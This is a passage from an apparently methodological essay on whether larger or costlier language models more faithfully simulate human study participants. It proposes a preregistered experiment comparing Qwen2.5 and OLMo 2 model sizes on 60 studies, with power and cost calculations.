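where r is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for them. In a study of moral dilemmas by David Broska and colleagues, adding 100,000 simulated decisions made 10,000 human ones worth at most 11,275, which implies an r of roughly 0.35. At that level, 1,000 respondents are worth 1,140. If a flagship model raised r to 0.45, they would be worth 1,254. The flagship would thus replace 114 more respondents, and a researcher who pays $5 for each could justify spending up to $570 more on it.

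Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic than Hullman and colleagues about the future of simulation. They think researchers can already use it for pilot and exploratory studies, and urge them to repeat their evaluations as models improve. They also recommend preregistering the models' predictions and human experts' forecasts before collecting human data. Schröder and colleagues advise psychologists not to use language models as participants. For other uses, they recommend varying the prompts, testing several models, checking the output against human data, and recording every prompt, model version and setting. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) adds that model updates can change behaviour without notice, so the record should include the date of each run. To compare prices, researchers also need to record the cost of each run.

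### An experiment that could settle the question

Two suitable open-weight families are Qwen2.5, with 3, 14 and 72 billion parameters, and OLMo 2, with 7, 13 and 32 billion. Both include a base model and an assistant model at every size, and OLMo 2's training text is public, so researchers can search it for the test materials. Running each of the twelve models under four specifications on 60 studies would produce 2,880 simulated studies. Researchers would use another 15 studies only to choose each model's specification.

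The 60 studies should have appeared after both families were trained. They could be split equally among opinion surveys, games and other decisions, and problems with correct answers, and include some null effects where possible. No prompt should exceed 4,096 tokens, the limit for OLMo 2. Every model would answer as the participants and also forecast the results. The researchers would preregister the comparison between the largest and smallest models as the main test.

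To cover price and openness, a comparison could also include the cheapest and the flagship model from each of two proprietary developers, and the best open-weight model of the same date. It would need to test these newer models on studies that were unpublished when their training ended.

| Position | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Larger models are more faithful | The largest model beats the smallest in both families, and the whole interval is above zero |
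| Size makes no practical difference | The whole interval is between −0.05 and 0.05 |
| Post-training cancels the gains from size | When playing participants, base models improve with size and assistants don't |
| Models can be too accurate | Larger assistants do better on opinions but worse on problems with correct answers |
| The specification matters more than size | Choosing it on separate studies raises the score more than moving from the smallest model to the largest |
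| A flagship is worth its price | It beats its developer's cheap model, and the respondents it replaces would cost more than the difference in price |
| Proprietary models are better | The best one beats the best open-weight model of the same date |

If s is 0.2, the interval for the main test would be about ±0.05 in each family. The post-training result depends on the difference between two size gaps, so its interval would be wider, about ±0.07 if the gaps vary independently.

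Showing that size makes no practical difference is harder than showing that it helps. With 60 studies, the measured gap would have to be almost exactly zero for the whole interval to fit between −0.05 and 0.05. If there were no true gap, it would take about 170 studies to have an 80% chance of this. Sixty studies would be enough to rule out a gap of 0.1.

Each new release would need another test. Preferably, some of the studies would be new, because later models may have been trained on the materials and results of the first round. Keeping some of the original studies private would allow direct comparisons between releases.
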